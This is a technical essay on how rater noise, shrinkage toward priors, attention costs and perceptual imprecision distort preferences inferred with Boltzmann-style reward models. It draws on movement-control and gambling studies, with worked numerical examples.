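Suppose the Bayesian rater described earlier, whose prior has mean μ and variance σ₀², compares answers A and B, which have true values v_A and v_B. The noise on the rater's impressions has standard deviation σ_A for A and σ_B for B. The rater shrinks each impression towards μ and picks the answer with the larger estimate.

The weight on the impression of A is w_A = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ_A²), and likewise for B. The estimates of A then scatter around μ + w_A · (v_A − μ) with a standard deviation of w_A · σ_A. Since the difference between two Gaussian estimates is also Gaussian,

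P(A over B) = Φ( [w_A · (v_A − μ) − w_B · (v_B − μ)] / √(w_A² σ_A² + w_B² σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given number.

If both answers have the same noise σ, the two weights are equal and cancel:

P(A over B) = Φ( (v_A − v_B) / (√2 · σ) ).

The prior drops out of the choice rule because shrinkage pulls the two estimates together without changing which one is larger. Michael Woodford's *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice* (2019) gives the same rule for Thurstone's model, which is nearly indistinguishable from Bradley-Terry for moderate gaps. With β = 1.2/σ, the two curves stay within about one percentage point of each other, so the layered model adds nothing in this case.

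A single β still describes every pair when noise also enters at a later stage, if that noise has the same standard deviation for every answer. Suppose the rater's valuation wavers, which adds noise with standard deviation τ to each estimate after shrinkage. The rule keeps its form, but √(σ² + τ²/w²) replaces σ, so β is smaller. Late noise affects choices more than early noise of the same size because shrinkage has already moved the estimates closer together. With σ = 2 and w = 0.2, late noise of 0.4 has the same effect as the early noise of 2.

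### A better answer that usually loses

Now suppose that answer A is long and hard to check, while B is short and easy to check. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1. A has a true value of 2 and a noise standard deviation of 2, and B has a true value of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The weights are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the rater's estimates average 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. The rater picks A, the better answer, only 24% of the time.

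No other way of using the same impressions would select answers of higher average value across all the pairs the rater might see, so the rater is not being careless.

Fitting the Boltzmann formula to these choices with β = 1 gives an estimate that A is worse by 1.15, when it is actually better by 1. No positive β corrects the sign. A developer who knew the true gap and fitted only β would get β = 0 and conclude that the rater was clicking at random. More data only makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer, as with the undeserved bonus for confident prose.

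Unequal noise alone would not reverse the order. In the table, only the noise on A varies, so the estimates of B still average 0.8. The last column describes a rater who takes each impression at face value.

| Noise on A | Average estimate of A | A wins, with shrinkage | Gap that a Boltzmann fit reports (β = 1) | A wins, without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 2.46 | 92% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 62% | 0.50 | 81% |
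| 2 | 0.4 | 24% | −1.15 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 7% | −2.57 | 60% |

Without shrinkage, extra noise moves the probability of choosing A towards 50% but never below it, whereas with shrinkage, A loses most comparisons once its noise exceeds 1.22.

The size of the effect therefore depends on whether raters know how noisy their impressions are. Herce Castañón and colleagues found that people ignored the noise that arose when they averaged evidence. Suppose our rater likewise allows for only a quarter of the noise variance on A. The weight on A rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which makes the rater's estimates of A more erratic. But the rater now chooses A, the better answer, more often than not (57% of the time).

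Shrinkage also helps bad answers that are hard to check. If A is worth −2 and B is worth −1, the average estimates are −0.4 and −0.8, and the worse answer wins 76% of the time. A developer can't correct for this with a fixed bonus for long answers, because a bonus that corrected the first pair would make the worse answer win even more often in this one. The problem would also be hard to notice, because long answers win half of their comparisons overall if the true values of both kinds of answer are spread evenly around the rater's prior mean. But if a model improves faster than raters' expectations of it, most of its answers will be better than raters expect, and those that are hard to check will tend to lose.

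### Is there evidence that the noise comes first?

The reversal depends on noise entering first and the rater then correcting for it. Economists who use random utility models usually assume instead that a person calculates each value correctly and noise enters at the end. Woodford questions this assumption, citing two classic results about perception.

In a 1909 experiment, Harry Hollingworth moved people's arms a set distance and asked them to reproduce the movement. They overestimated the shorter distances in each session and underestimated the longer ones. They overestimated a 70 mm movement when it was among the shortest in the session and underestimated it when it was among the longest. Shrinkage toward a prior predicts this pattern if people learn the prior from recent examples.

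In the second, which David Green and John Swets described in 1966, a listener had to say whether a faint tone was present in static. When the tone became more frequent, the listener reported it more often, both when it was there and when it wasn't. If each sound produced a finished perception with random error added, the error rates would not have depended on how common the tone was. The result makes sense if the listener interprets a noisy signal according to how likely the tone is.

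In these models, estimates are biased only to the extent that they are noisy, so Woodford argues that one set of parameters should govern both bias and noise. Reward models with a separate correction for length or style treat bias and noise as unrelated. But both experiments used simple physical stimuli, so they don't establish that raters shrink their judgments of written answers by even roughly the right amount.

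### What 100 ratings are worth when errors persist

The Boltzmann formula also assumes that errors are independent from one rating to the next, whereas measured errors in several tasks are correlated. Suppose one rater scores 100 answers, and the correlation between consecutive errors is ρ = 0.3, between errors two ratings apart 0.3² = 0.09, and so on. This pattern is first-order autocorrelation. It increases the variance of the average error by a factor of about (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ), so the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information is

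100 · (1 − 0.3) / (1 + 0.3) ≈ 54.

A developer who assumes independence would calculate 95% confidence intervals that contain the truth only about 85% of the time. If the rater only picks winners between evenly matched answers, less information is lost, because a choice records the direction of an error but not its size. A hundred such choices carry about as much information as 65 independent ones.

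This dependence makes the fitted rewards look more certain than they are, but does not bias them much. It is milder than the constant correlation in the earlier example, because each additional rating still adds about half as much information as an independent one.

### Active inference and a β that varies

Active inference contains its own version of the Boltzmann formula. An active-inference agent has a preference distribution, p_C, instead of a reward function, and p_C gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes a preference as "simply something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards". Whether goals can be beliefs is disputed, but the choice rule works the same either way.

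van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, set out the rule step by step. The agent considers a number of policies, which here means planned sequences of actions. For each policy π, it predicts which hidden states and observations would follow. It then calculates the information gain, the average amount by which those observations would change its beliefs about the hidden states, and the utility, the average log-probability of the observations under p_C. The expected free energy G combines the two:

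G(π) = −( information gain + E[ln p_C(o)] ).

The agent chooses policy π with probability proportional to exp(−γ · G(π)), takes its first action, observes the result and starts again. Van Oostrum and colleagues leave out the precision γ, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* includes it and interprets it as the agent's confidence in its policies.

*A formal model of interpersonal inference* builds the preference distribution from an ordinary reward function r, making p_C proportional to exp(b · r) for some constant b. If every option offers the same information and leads to its outcome with certainty, the choice rule is then exactly Boltzmann rationality with rationality parameter β = γ · b, where γ is the agent's confidence in its plans and b is the strength of its preferences. When the options offer different amounts of information, γ and b have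 different effects, because γ multiplies both the information and utility terms while b multiplies only the utility term.

An example from van Oostrum and colleagues shows how the information term affects choices. An agent stands at the centre of a T-shaped maze, with a reward equally likely to be in the left or right arm. A cue at another location reveals which. The agent's preferences are 3 for a reward, 2 for nothing and 1 for a loss, and the published probabilities treat these numbers as log-preferences. Entering an arm blindly therefore has an average utility of 2, the same as visiting the cue or staying put, so the options differ only in the information they provide. The agent first visits the cue 30% of the time, enters each arm 27% of the time and stays at the centre 15% of the time. After reading the cue, it has nothing left to learn, so only utility affects its choice. By the same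 formula, it then enters the correct arm 52% of the time at γ = 1 and 90% of the time at γ = 3.

An observer who assumed that the agent cared only about immediate reward would infer from the first move that the cue's location is worth 0.69 more than the centre. A better observer would see that the agent visits the cue to get a later reward, and a Boltzmann agent that plans ahead would also visit it for that reason. The two theories predict different choices only when the information is of no use. In the maze, the agent's most probable plan is to visit the cue twice, although the second visit would give it no new information. This happens because the calculation approximates G by scoring each step separately, and so counts the same information twice.

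For most rater data, the information term makes little difference. Once a rater has read both answers, they learn no more by clicking on A than by clicking on B, so the term cancels. It could matter in a live chat, where the chosen reply determines how the conversation continues. A curious user might pick a reply because it would take the conversation in an unfamiliar direction, and a Boltzmann fit would count this as a preference for the reply itself.

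The precision γ may matter more. Friston and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, treat it as a quantity that the brain has to estimate, where conventional models treat it as a fixed trait. In their version, the value of a policy is minus the divergence between the outcomes the agent can reach and those it wants, so the value is zero at best. With the settings they chose, the estimated precision is

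γ = 8 / (1 + expected shortfall),

where the shortfall is that divergence averaged over states and policies. Precision is 8 when the goal is certain, 4 at a shortfall of 1 and 1 at a shortfall of 7.

In a simulated game of 16 rounds, an agent held a low offer that could be withdrawn or replaced by a high one at any time. Precision declined gradually while the agent waited, then rose to its maximum of 8 when the high offer arrived in round 11. In another run, the low offer was withdrawn and precision fell because the agent could no longer achieve its goal.

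If raters behaved like this, they would choose more consistently between two good answers than between two bad ones. If both pairs had a gap of 0.5 in log-preference, a rater would pick the better answer 88% of the time with γ = 4 for the good pair, and 62% of the time with γ = 1 for the bad pair. A Boltzmann model fitted with a constant β would estimate the gap between the good answers to be four times as large as the gap between the bad ones.

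Evidence for this account in people is limited. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* fitted people's choices with a model of this kind and an expected-utility model, estimating each person's prior precision and preferences for snacks. The comparison favoured the first model, but it tested the extra term in the value of a choice more directly than the claim that precision changes from moment to moment.

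The choice rule is not settled either. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, use a softmax to assign probabilities to policies, but their agents always take the action with the highest total probability. *As One and Many* adds a second softmax, with its own inverse temperature, for the final choice of action. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) does not use expected free energy, so even the reward for information is optional. Torresan and colleagues also point out that researchers have given hardly any attention to how to specify the preference distribution. This is a serious gap for reward inference, because the preference distribution is what a developer wants to learn.

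### Raters who decide how closely to look

So far the rater has expected the same of both answers. Suppose instead that the rater expects answers with citations to be better by 0.5. If both answers have the same noise, with standard deviation σ, this expectation has the same effect as adding 0.5 · σ²/σ₀² to the value of the answer with citations, where σ₀² is the prior variance. With a prior variance of 1, this bonus is 0.125 when σ is 0.5 and 2 when σ is 2. Changing β doesn't remove the bonus, but adding a separate term for citations would, as long as the noise stayed the same.

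In the theory of rational inattention, the rater chooses how much noise to accept. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study a person who can investigate the options in any way before choosing, at a cost of λ per unit of uncertainty removed. They measure uncertainty by entropy, so the cost is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person would have to ask. The best strategy leads to

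P(A) = P⁰(A) · exp(v_A / λ) / Σ P⁰(c) · exp(v_c / λ),

where P⁰ is the probability of choosing each option before the person has investigated anything. It depends on prior beliefs and on λ, but not on the actual values.

If the options look alike in advance, the P⁰ terms are equal and cancel, leaving the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. This is a fifth derivation of the formula, after the four described earlier, and it explains β as the inverse of the cost of attention.

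When one option looks worse in advance, the rater may hardly examine it. Suppose a rater knows that a familiar kind of answer is worth 0.5, and believes that an unfamiliar one has a 40% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. We solved the model for the cases where the unfamiliar answer is better. The rater chooses it 81% of the time if λ = 0.25, 52% if λ = 0.5 and 14% if λ = 1. Above λ = 1.23, the rater doesn't examine the unfamiliar answer at all and always picks the familiar one. A Boltzmann rater with β = 1 would choose the better answer 62% of the time.

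Rational inattention doesn't reproduce the earlier example with a long answer and a short one. If both answers have the same prior, the rater is always more likely than not to choose the better one. This is because effort in this model depends only on how much uncertainty the rater removes, so checking a long proof takes no more effort than checking a spelling if both are equally uncertain. That is implausible for raters, so the model with fixed noise better describes choices between answers that differ in how hard they are to check.

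The two models also make different predictions when an option improves. Matějka and McKay prove that under rational inattention, making an option better in the rater's prior never makes the rater less likely to choose it. This can fail when the source of information is fixed. In their example, option 1 is worth −2 or 4 with equal probability, and option 2 is worth 0 in the first case and −2 in the second. The person sees only a noisy signal of option 2's value, but it is accurate enough to tell 0 from −2, so it reveals which case holds. The person picks the better option in each case, and so chooses each option half the time. If option 2 improves so that it is always worth 0, the signal no longer reveals anything. The person then always takes option 1, whose average value is 1, so the improvement lowers option 2's chance of being chosen from one half to zero.

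With three or more options, rational inattention departs further from the Boltzmann formula. It handles the bus problem correctly, because a person who knows that the two buses are equivalent treats them as one option. It also allows a new option to make an old one more popular, which is impossible in any random utility model. A high-stakes third option can give a person reason to investigate, and they may then find that an option they had neglected is the best.

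### Answers that are easy to compare

In the Bayesian probit of Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, some pairs are easier to compare than others, even when the rater knows no more about either option on its own. The model does this by letting the noise on different options be correlated. Suppose two answers are drafts of the same text, and a rater who misjudges one tends to misjudge the other in the same direction. If the correlation is c and both answers have noise σ, the choice rule becomes

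P(A over B) = Φ( (v_A − v_B) / (σ · √(2 · (1 − c))) ).

At σ = 1, a rater facing a gap of 1 picks the better draft 76% of the time if the errors on the two drafts are independent, and 94% of the time if the errors have correlation c = 0.8. The rate rises because shared errors cancel. In a Boltzmann model this is the same as multiplying β by 2.2, so a fit with one β would exaggerate small differences between similar drafts.

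Correlated noise also explains the attraction effect, in which adding a poor option can make raters more likely to choose a similar, better one. A rater might be unable to tell whether A or B is better, but easily see that a third answer, C, is a slightly worse version of A. If the rater's prior for each answer has mean 0 and variance 1, learning that A beats C raises A's expected value to 0.56, the average of the larger of two random draws from that prior. B's expected value stays at 0, so the rater now picks A. Under the Boltzmann formula, adding C cannot change the odds between A and B.

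Natenzon shows that the model can identify stable preferences behind choices that vary with context, and that it can outperform random utility models on data about frogs' mating choices. The attraction effect does not arise when raters see two answers at a time, but it could when they rank several together.

### Which departures can a single β absorb?

A single β is enough if the log-odds of every choice are proportional to the difference in value, with the same constant for every pair. Only some of the departures above satisfy this condition.

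| Departure from the Boltzmann model | Can one β absorb it? | What the fit needs otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Gaussian noise on every answer, before or after shrinkage | Yes, almost exactly | – |
| Errors that persist between ratings | Yes, but the rewards look too certain | A smaller effective sample size |
| Consistency that varies between pairs, through similarity or precision | No, the sizes of the gaps are wrong | A separate β for each kind of pair |
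| Expectations that favour one kind of answer | No, the order can be wrong | An offset, which grows with the noise |
| Unequal noise within a pair, with shrinkage | No, the order can be wrong | A separate weight for each answer |
| Effects of a third option | No | A model of the whole set of options |

If β varies between pairs, a reward model fitted with a single β can misrank answers that no rater has compared directly, even when the better answer in each rated pair wins most of its comparisons. Suppose A is better than C by 1, but the pair is hard to compare and β is 0.5. B is better than C by only 0.5, but this pair is easy to compare and β is 2. A fit that sets β to 1 for both pairs puts A ahead of C by 0.5 and B ahead of C by 1. It therefore ranks B above A, although A is the better answer.

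## Does modelling the stages of noise recover people's goals better in movement tasks?

Researchers who study movement have already built the kind of model that raters would need. They model a person with separate noise in the senses and the muscles, then infer the goals behind the observed movements. This method, called inverse optimal control, is reward inference with the sign reversed, since it usually infers a cost function that the person tries to minimise. In simulations, it recovers parameters much more accurately than methods with a simpler account of noise. The evidence from real people is more limited, and the method relies on measurements that nobody has for raters.

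### Noise that grows with the signal

Motor noise grows with the size of the command, so a push twice as hard is about twice as variable. Sensory noise likewise grows with the size of the stimulus, which is known as Weber's law. For example, someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 needs a difference of about 20 grams to tell two weights apart at around one kilogram.

People can plan around motor noise. Suppose the error in each push has a standard deviation of 10% of the push's size. A single push of 10 units then has an error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, while ten pushes of 1 unit with independent errors cover the same distance with a standard deviation of only about 0.32. Someone who moves gently may therefore be doing so because they want to be accurate, rather than because they dislike effort.

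Suppose a person slides a puck towards a target 10 units away. A push of strength u moves the puck u units on average, with a standard deviation of σ · u. The person wants to minimise the squared miss plus an effort cost of r · u². The expected total is

(u − 10)² + σ² · u² + r · u²,

which is smallest at u = 10 / (1 + r + σ²).

With r = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the best push is 9.52. An observer who assumes that the noise has a constant size expects a push of 10 / (1 + r), and so infers that r is 0.05, five times its true value. Watching more pushes doesn't correct this, because the average push stays at 9.52. The pucks scatter around their average position with a standard deviation of 1.9. An observer with the right noise model can use this scatter to estimate σ and subtract σ² from 0.05 to get the correct effort cost.

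Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, prove a general version of this point for linear systems with quadratic costs. The average movement depends on the costs but not on the size of the noise when the noise is Gaussian and constant, whereas it depends on both when the noise depends on the signal.

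### Working back from a reach to its costs

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor*, developed a method for inferring costs when both kinds of signal-dependent noise are present. With a single number x for the state of the hand, their model of the person is

x_next = a · x + b · u + fixed motor noise + (noise proportional to u),

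y = x + fixed sensory noise + (noise proportional to x).

Here u is the motor command and y is what the person perceives. The constants a and b describe the physics of the arm. The person never has direct access to x and acts on an estimate x̃, which they update by

x̃_next = a · x̃ + b · u + K · (y − x̃) + internal noise.

The term y − x̃ is a prediction error, and K is the weight on it, much like the weight in the shrinkage formula. The person then chooses the command u = −L · x̃, where L sets how strongly they correct a perceived deviation. The best K and L minimise the expected sum of the penalties for deviations and effort. They can be calculated separately if the noise is constant, but signal-dependent noise makes each depend on the other, so the calculation alternates between them until both stop changing.

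The observer's problem is harder than the person's, because the observer sees only the movement. The perceptions y, the estimate x̃ and the commands u all stay hidden. Schultheis and colleagues therefore keep a probability distribution over what the person currently believes. For any candidate set of costs, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Work out K and L for a person with those costs.
2. Start with a distribution over the person's belief, and use the equations above to predict the next position of the hand together with the person's next belief.
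3. Record how probable the position that the hand actually reached was under this prediction.
4. Use that position to update the distribution over the person's belief, and go back to step 2.

The method multiplies the probabilities from step 3 to get the likelihood of the whole movement, then searches for the costs that make the movement most likely. Multiplying the uncertain belief by random noise produces a distribution that isn't Gaussian, so the method approximates it at each step with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

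To test the method, Schultheis and colleagues simulated reaches with known costs for effort and for the hand's final velocity and acceleration. With 100 reaches, the typical error in the logarithm of an inferred cost was 0.027. When they repeated the inference without signal-dependent noise, the error was 1.766. Giving the noise a constant size equal to the true average, which an experimenter would not normally know, reduced the error only to 0.702. If these are natural logarithms, the estimates were typically off by about 3% with the right noise model, by a factor of 2 with the right average noise and by a factor of 6 with neither.

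This is strong evidence that the form of the noise matters as well as its amount. But the simulated person followed exactly the model the method assumes, and the method was given the physics and the noise levels, so it only had to infer the costs. The only application to real movements used a rhesus monkey's reaches. Simulations with the inferred costs looked convincingly like those reaches, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so the comparison tests how well the model fits the movements, not whether the method recovers the monkey's goals.

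### Comparison with a relative of the Boltzmann model

Schultheis and colleagues compared their method with versions that had simpler noise, but not with the Boltzmann approach. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, came closer to doing so. Their baseline was a maximum causal entropy model, which extends Boltzmann rationality to sequences of actions. In state x, it gives action u the probability density

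exp(Q(x, u) − V(x)),

where Q is the expected value of taking the action and continuing from there, and V makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and with long-run value in place of immediate reward.

Data can distinguish the two accounts of variability. In a linear task with quadratic costs, the maximum-entropy model predicts Gaussian variation around the best action, and this variation shrinks as mistakes are penalized more heavily. Motor noise instead grows with the strength of the command, even when mistakes are heavily penalized. Straub and colleagues' method models sensory and motor noise explicitly and also allows for maximum-entropy randomness in the person's choice of actions. It handles nonlinear dynamics, such as those of a jointed arm, by approximating them as linear around the observed path.

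They simulated four tasks. In the first, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. In the second, an agent walks to a target while judging its distance and direction. The other two are standard control problems: swinging a pendulum upright, and moving a cart while balancing a pole on it. For each task they drew 100 sets of costs and noise levels, simulated 50 movements per set, and measured the error in each inferred parameter as a share of its true value.

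| Task | Median error, explicit noise | Median error, maximum-entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 11% | 93% |
| Navigation | 31% | 199% |
| Pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Cart and pole | 41% | 382% |

On three of the four tasks, the baseline's error was above 100%, which is the error from guessing zero for every parameter. However, these figures exaggerate the explicit model's advantage at recovering goals, because they combine errors in the costs with errors in the noise levels. The baseline was especially bad at estimating noise, since it has no model of imperfect perception. It also had to use reconstructed motor commands because the real ones were hidden. As in the earlier study, the simulated agents suited the explicit model.

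### A detour that looks like a preference

The light-dark task shows how ignoring perception could lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. An agent has to reach a target in a room with a light at horizontal position 5. It is unsure where it is, and its perception of its own position has noise with a standard deviation of

σ · |horizontal position − 5|.

With σ = 0.2, the noise is 1 unit at position 0 and zero at the light. A sensible agent first walks towards the light, away from the target, and turns back once it knows where it is. An observer who assumes that the agent always knows its position will have trouble explaining the detour, unless they also assume that the agent likes being in the light. The cue in the T-shaped maze raised the same problem.

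Straub and colleagues simulated 100 walks by an agent with no preference for light. Their method inferred almost no preference and roughly the right amount of perceptual noise. The maximum-entropy baseline also identified the target, but it wrongly attributed the agent's detour to a preference for the lit side of the room.

This example is less conclusive than it looks. When Straub and colleagues repeated the test with 100 different sets of parameters, the two methods estimated the liking for the light about equally well, and the baseline was better at locating the target. The explicit model was clearly better only at estimating the perceptual noise. The methods may have done about equally well on the light because every agent in the larger test had at least a slight liking for it, which left out the case in which the baseline had failed. The preference may also be hard for any method to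 detect, since in a separate simulation, giving an agent that already sought information an additional liking for the light hardly changed its path.

### People with mistaken beliefs

So far, the simulated person has had noisy perceptions but a correct understanding of the task. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) allows that understanding to be wrong. It assumes that the agent acts optimally according to an internal model, whose parameters may differ from the true parameters of the world. For example, someone who overestimates their walking speed will stop short of their goal, and an observer who doesn't allow for the mistaken belief will infer that they wanted to stop there.

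Kwon and colleagues tested this approach, called inverse rational control, in a task called "catching fireflies". A target flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual world, and the agent has to stop near where it appeared, judging its own movement only from how the ground appears to flow past. Finding the best behaviour for each possible internal model would be slow, so the researchers trained one neural network to act well under all of them. They then searched for the internal model and rewards that best explained the agent's behaviour, averaging over the perceptions it might have had. Estimates from 500 attempts closely matched the true values. But the agents were again simulated, and the researchers didn't compare the approach with any other method.

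Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, applied the same idea to real people. Three participants used a computer mouse to follow a blob that drifted randomly across a screen. The full model included perceptual noise, motor noise, a cost of effort and each person's beliefs about how the blob moved. It predicted the tracking far better than a model with perceptual noise alone, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Two participants behaved as though the blob had a velocity that carried it along, although it had none.

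The same people also took a standard test of how precisely they could judge the blobs' position, which provides an independent check on the inferred perceptual noise. For the five easiest blobs, the full model's estimate from tracking was on average 2.39 times the value from the standard test, compared with 3.46 times for the perception-only model. The original article reported ratios of 1.20 and 1.73. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), *Correction*, explains that the code multiplied by √2 where it should have divided. The full model is still the better of the two and predicts behaviour very well, but it overestimates perceptual noise by a factor of more than two. There was no independent measure of effort costs, so the inferred costs could be equally far off.

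### When the goal is known

To test whether a method recovers a real person's goal, an experimenter needs to know the goal. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024) therefore told people what to aim for. Participants moved one hand to keep an unstable cursor on a screen for six seconds. The researchers told six participants to keep the cursor at the centre, and another six to keep it still, wherever it was.

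The researchers used a model that included noise and delays to simulate movements under each goal, then trained a classifier on those movements. The classifier used only two measurements from each attempt, the typical size of the cursor's displacement and of its velocity. Although it was not trained on any human data, it correctly identified the overall goal of all twelve people.

This is the best evidence that a model of movement can reveal what real people are trying to do. It is weaker evidence for modelling noise in detail, because changing the amount of noise in the simulations changed how often they succeeded but not the patterns that distinguished the two goals. Detailed noise models probably matter less when the candidate goals are few and very different. Reward inference is closer to having many similar candidates, because a developer wants a number for every possible answer. None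 of these human experiments compared an explicit noise model with a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy one, so the explicit model's large advantage has been shown only in simulation.

### Would it work for raters?

The basic mechanism carries over most easily. A person who allows for their own noise behaves differently on average, and an observer who ignores that allowance will mistake the difference for a preference, as with the puck and the Bayesian rater's hard-to-check answers.

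Correcting the mistake is much harder with raters. In a movement task, an experimenter can measure the weight of an arm, write the equation that moves a cursor and record where the target is. A developer has no equation for how a rater's impression forms while reading, and usually no record of an answer's true quality. Some researchers are trying to work with less information. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (2025) addresses the case where parameters of the system are also unknown, and *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, presents inverse modelling of natural behaviour as a way forward. But both still concern behaviour in a physical world that the experimenter can measure.

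Movement also provides more data. A reach is a long series of positions, and each position carries some information about the person's noise and goals. Even a single number per attempt can be enough, as with the puck, where the average distance and the scatter gave two equations for two unknowns. A pair of answers gives only one number, the share of raters who chose A, for the same two unknowns. Richer responses don't guarantee that the unknowns can be separated, though. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) analysed how accurately one person produced a required force, and the estimate of that person's prior beliefs depended heavily on the assumed cost function.

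If a developer has to guess the noise, a layered model can be worse than ignoring the noise. Suppose the observer of the puck knows that the noise is proportional to the push but assumes σ = 0.25 instead of 0.2. The observer then subtracts 0.0625 from 0.05 and gets an effort cost of −0.0125, which would mean the person enjoys effort. Ignoring the noise gives an effort cost of 0.05, which at least has the right sign.

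A developer could try to measure the noise separately, for instance by planting known errors in answers and recording how often each rater notices them. This would bring rating closer to the movement experiments. But the measured noise would also have to apply to ordinary answers, where the flaws may be of a different kind and the rater may read more or less carefully. Straub and Rothkopf's corrected result is a reason for caution, because their two estimates of perceptual noise differed by a factor of more than two even though they came from the same three people looking at the same blobs.

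## Does noisy perception of value change what a person seems to prefer?

In gambling tasks, noise in how people perceive sums of money can look exactly like a dislike of risk. These tasks fall between movement tasks and chatbot ratings because the experimenter knows every amount on offer, as in a reaching task, but can only infer how much a person values it, as with a rater.

### A coin flip with blurred amounts

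*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2020) models a person who chooses between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. The person only wants to have as much money as possible on average. They can read the printed numbers, but they judge the offer with an approximate sense of size, as people do when they estimate the number of dots in a cloud without counting. Such judgments follow Weber's law, so the model represents each amount as its logarithm plus Gaussian noise with a constant standard deviation ν.

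The person expects the logarithms of amounts to vary with a standard deviation of σ, and shrinks each impression towards the average with weight α = σ² / (σ² + ν²). They take the gamble if p times their estimate of X exceeds their estimate of C, which happens with probability

P(gamble) = Φ( [log(X/C) − (1/α) · log(1/p)] / (√2 · ν) ).

Suppose α = 0.8 and the person can choose between a sure $10 and a coin flip that pays only on a win. The two options have the same expected value if the prize is $20. But shrinkage pulls the perceived amounts together, so $20 typically feels only 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as large as $10, which is not enough to make up for winning only half the time. The person is equally likely to choose either option when the prize is $10 · 2^(1/0.8) = $23.78.

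An economist who assumed accurate perception would explain this with a curved utility function and conclude that the person likes safety. If money has utility x^0.8, the flip is worth 0.5 · X^0.8 and the sure amount 10^0.8, and these are equal at the same $23.78. An assistant that had learned this utility function would decline a flip for $22 on the person's behalf, although the person would be better off by their own standard if it accepted.

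The prior cancelled out in the earlier example of two equally noisy answers, but it doesn't here because the person shrinks the amounts and not the probability, which they know exactly. So the size of the apparent taste depends on the noise, as the table shows for σ = 0.4.

| Noise ν | Weight α | Prize needed to give up $10 | Apparent utility | Accepts a flip for $22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $20.00 | x | 100% |
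| 0.1 | 0.94 | $20.89 | x^0.94 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | $23.78 | x^0.8 | 39% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | $40.00 | x^0.5 | 15% |

The effect can be modest. In a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, one participant paid 5 cents for a coin flip about half the time when the prize was 10.7 cents, 7% more than the fair prize of 10 cents.

The model also explains why people often gamble to avoid a loss. Shrinkage makes a 50% chance of losing $20 feel milder than losing $10 for certain. With ν = 0.2, the person would choose the gamble 73% of the time.

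### Does it beat random utility?

Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 students, who each made several hundred choices between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of up to four times as much. According to the formula, only the ratio of the risky amount to the sure amount, X/C, matters, so multiplying both amounts by the same number should not change the students' choices. The results came close to this prediction, except that the students responded less sharply to the ratio at the highest sure amount.

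The researchers compared their model with two random utility models with a curved utility of money, one of which was the Boltzmann formula. Each model had two free parameters. Even when every student had their own parameters, the perceptual model fitted better than the Boltzmann version, with a Bayes factor above 10²⁶.

This result is better evidence about the noise than about the taste for safety. If the noise in utility has a constant size, people should choose more consistently as the stakes rise, and the students didn't. But a random utility model can avoid this prediction by adding Gaussian noise to the logarithm of each option's expected utility. It then gives the same choice probabilities as the perceptual model, with a real taste for safety in place of shrinkage. To tell the two models apart, an experimenter has to change the noise and see whether the apparent taste changes too.

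### Noise from memory and in the brain

In *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude*, De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) changed the noise by presenting the options one after the other. Thirty people chose between a sure payoff and a 55% chance of a larger one, each shown as a cloud of one-franc coins. Participants had to hold the first amount in memory, which should make their estimate of it noisier and pull that estimate further towards the average. A small prize shown first should therefore seem larger than it is, and a large one smaller.

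A risk-neutral person needs a gamble with a 55% chance of winning to pay 1.82 times the sure amount (1/0.55). When the gamble came first, participants needed 1.72 times the sure amount at the lowest stakes and 2.68 times at the highest. The same people seemed slightly risk-seeking at low stakes and strongly risk-averse at high stakes, although the uncertainty around the low-stakes figure includes risk neutrality.

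The researchers' model allowed noise to differ between the two positions and priors to differ between safe and risky amounts. It predicted choices better than four simpler models, by at least 21 standard errors. One of the four, a standard expected-utility model, could not represent the order of the options, so it could not predict the effect.

Participants did the task in two brain scanners. The researchers used activity in the right parietal cortex, part of which responds to number, to estimate the first amount and the uncertainty in the brain's signal about it. People with more uncertain signals behaved as though they perceived the first amount more noisily (r = 0.46 in one scanner and 0.41 in the other). This replicates an earlier finding by the same group.

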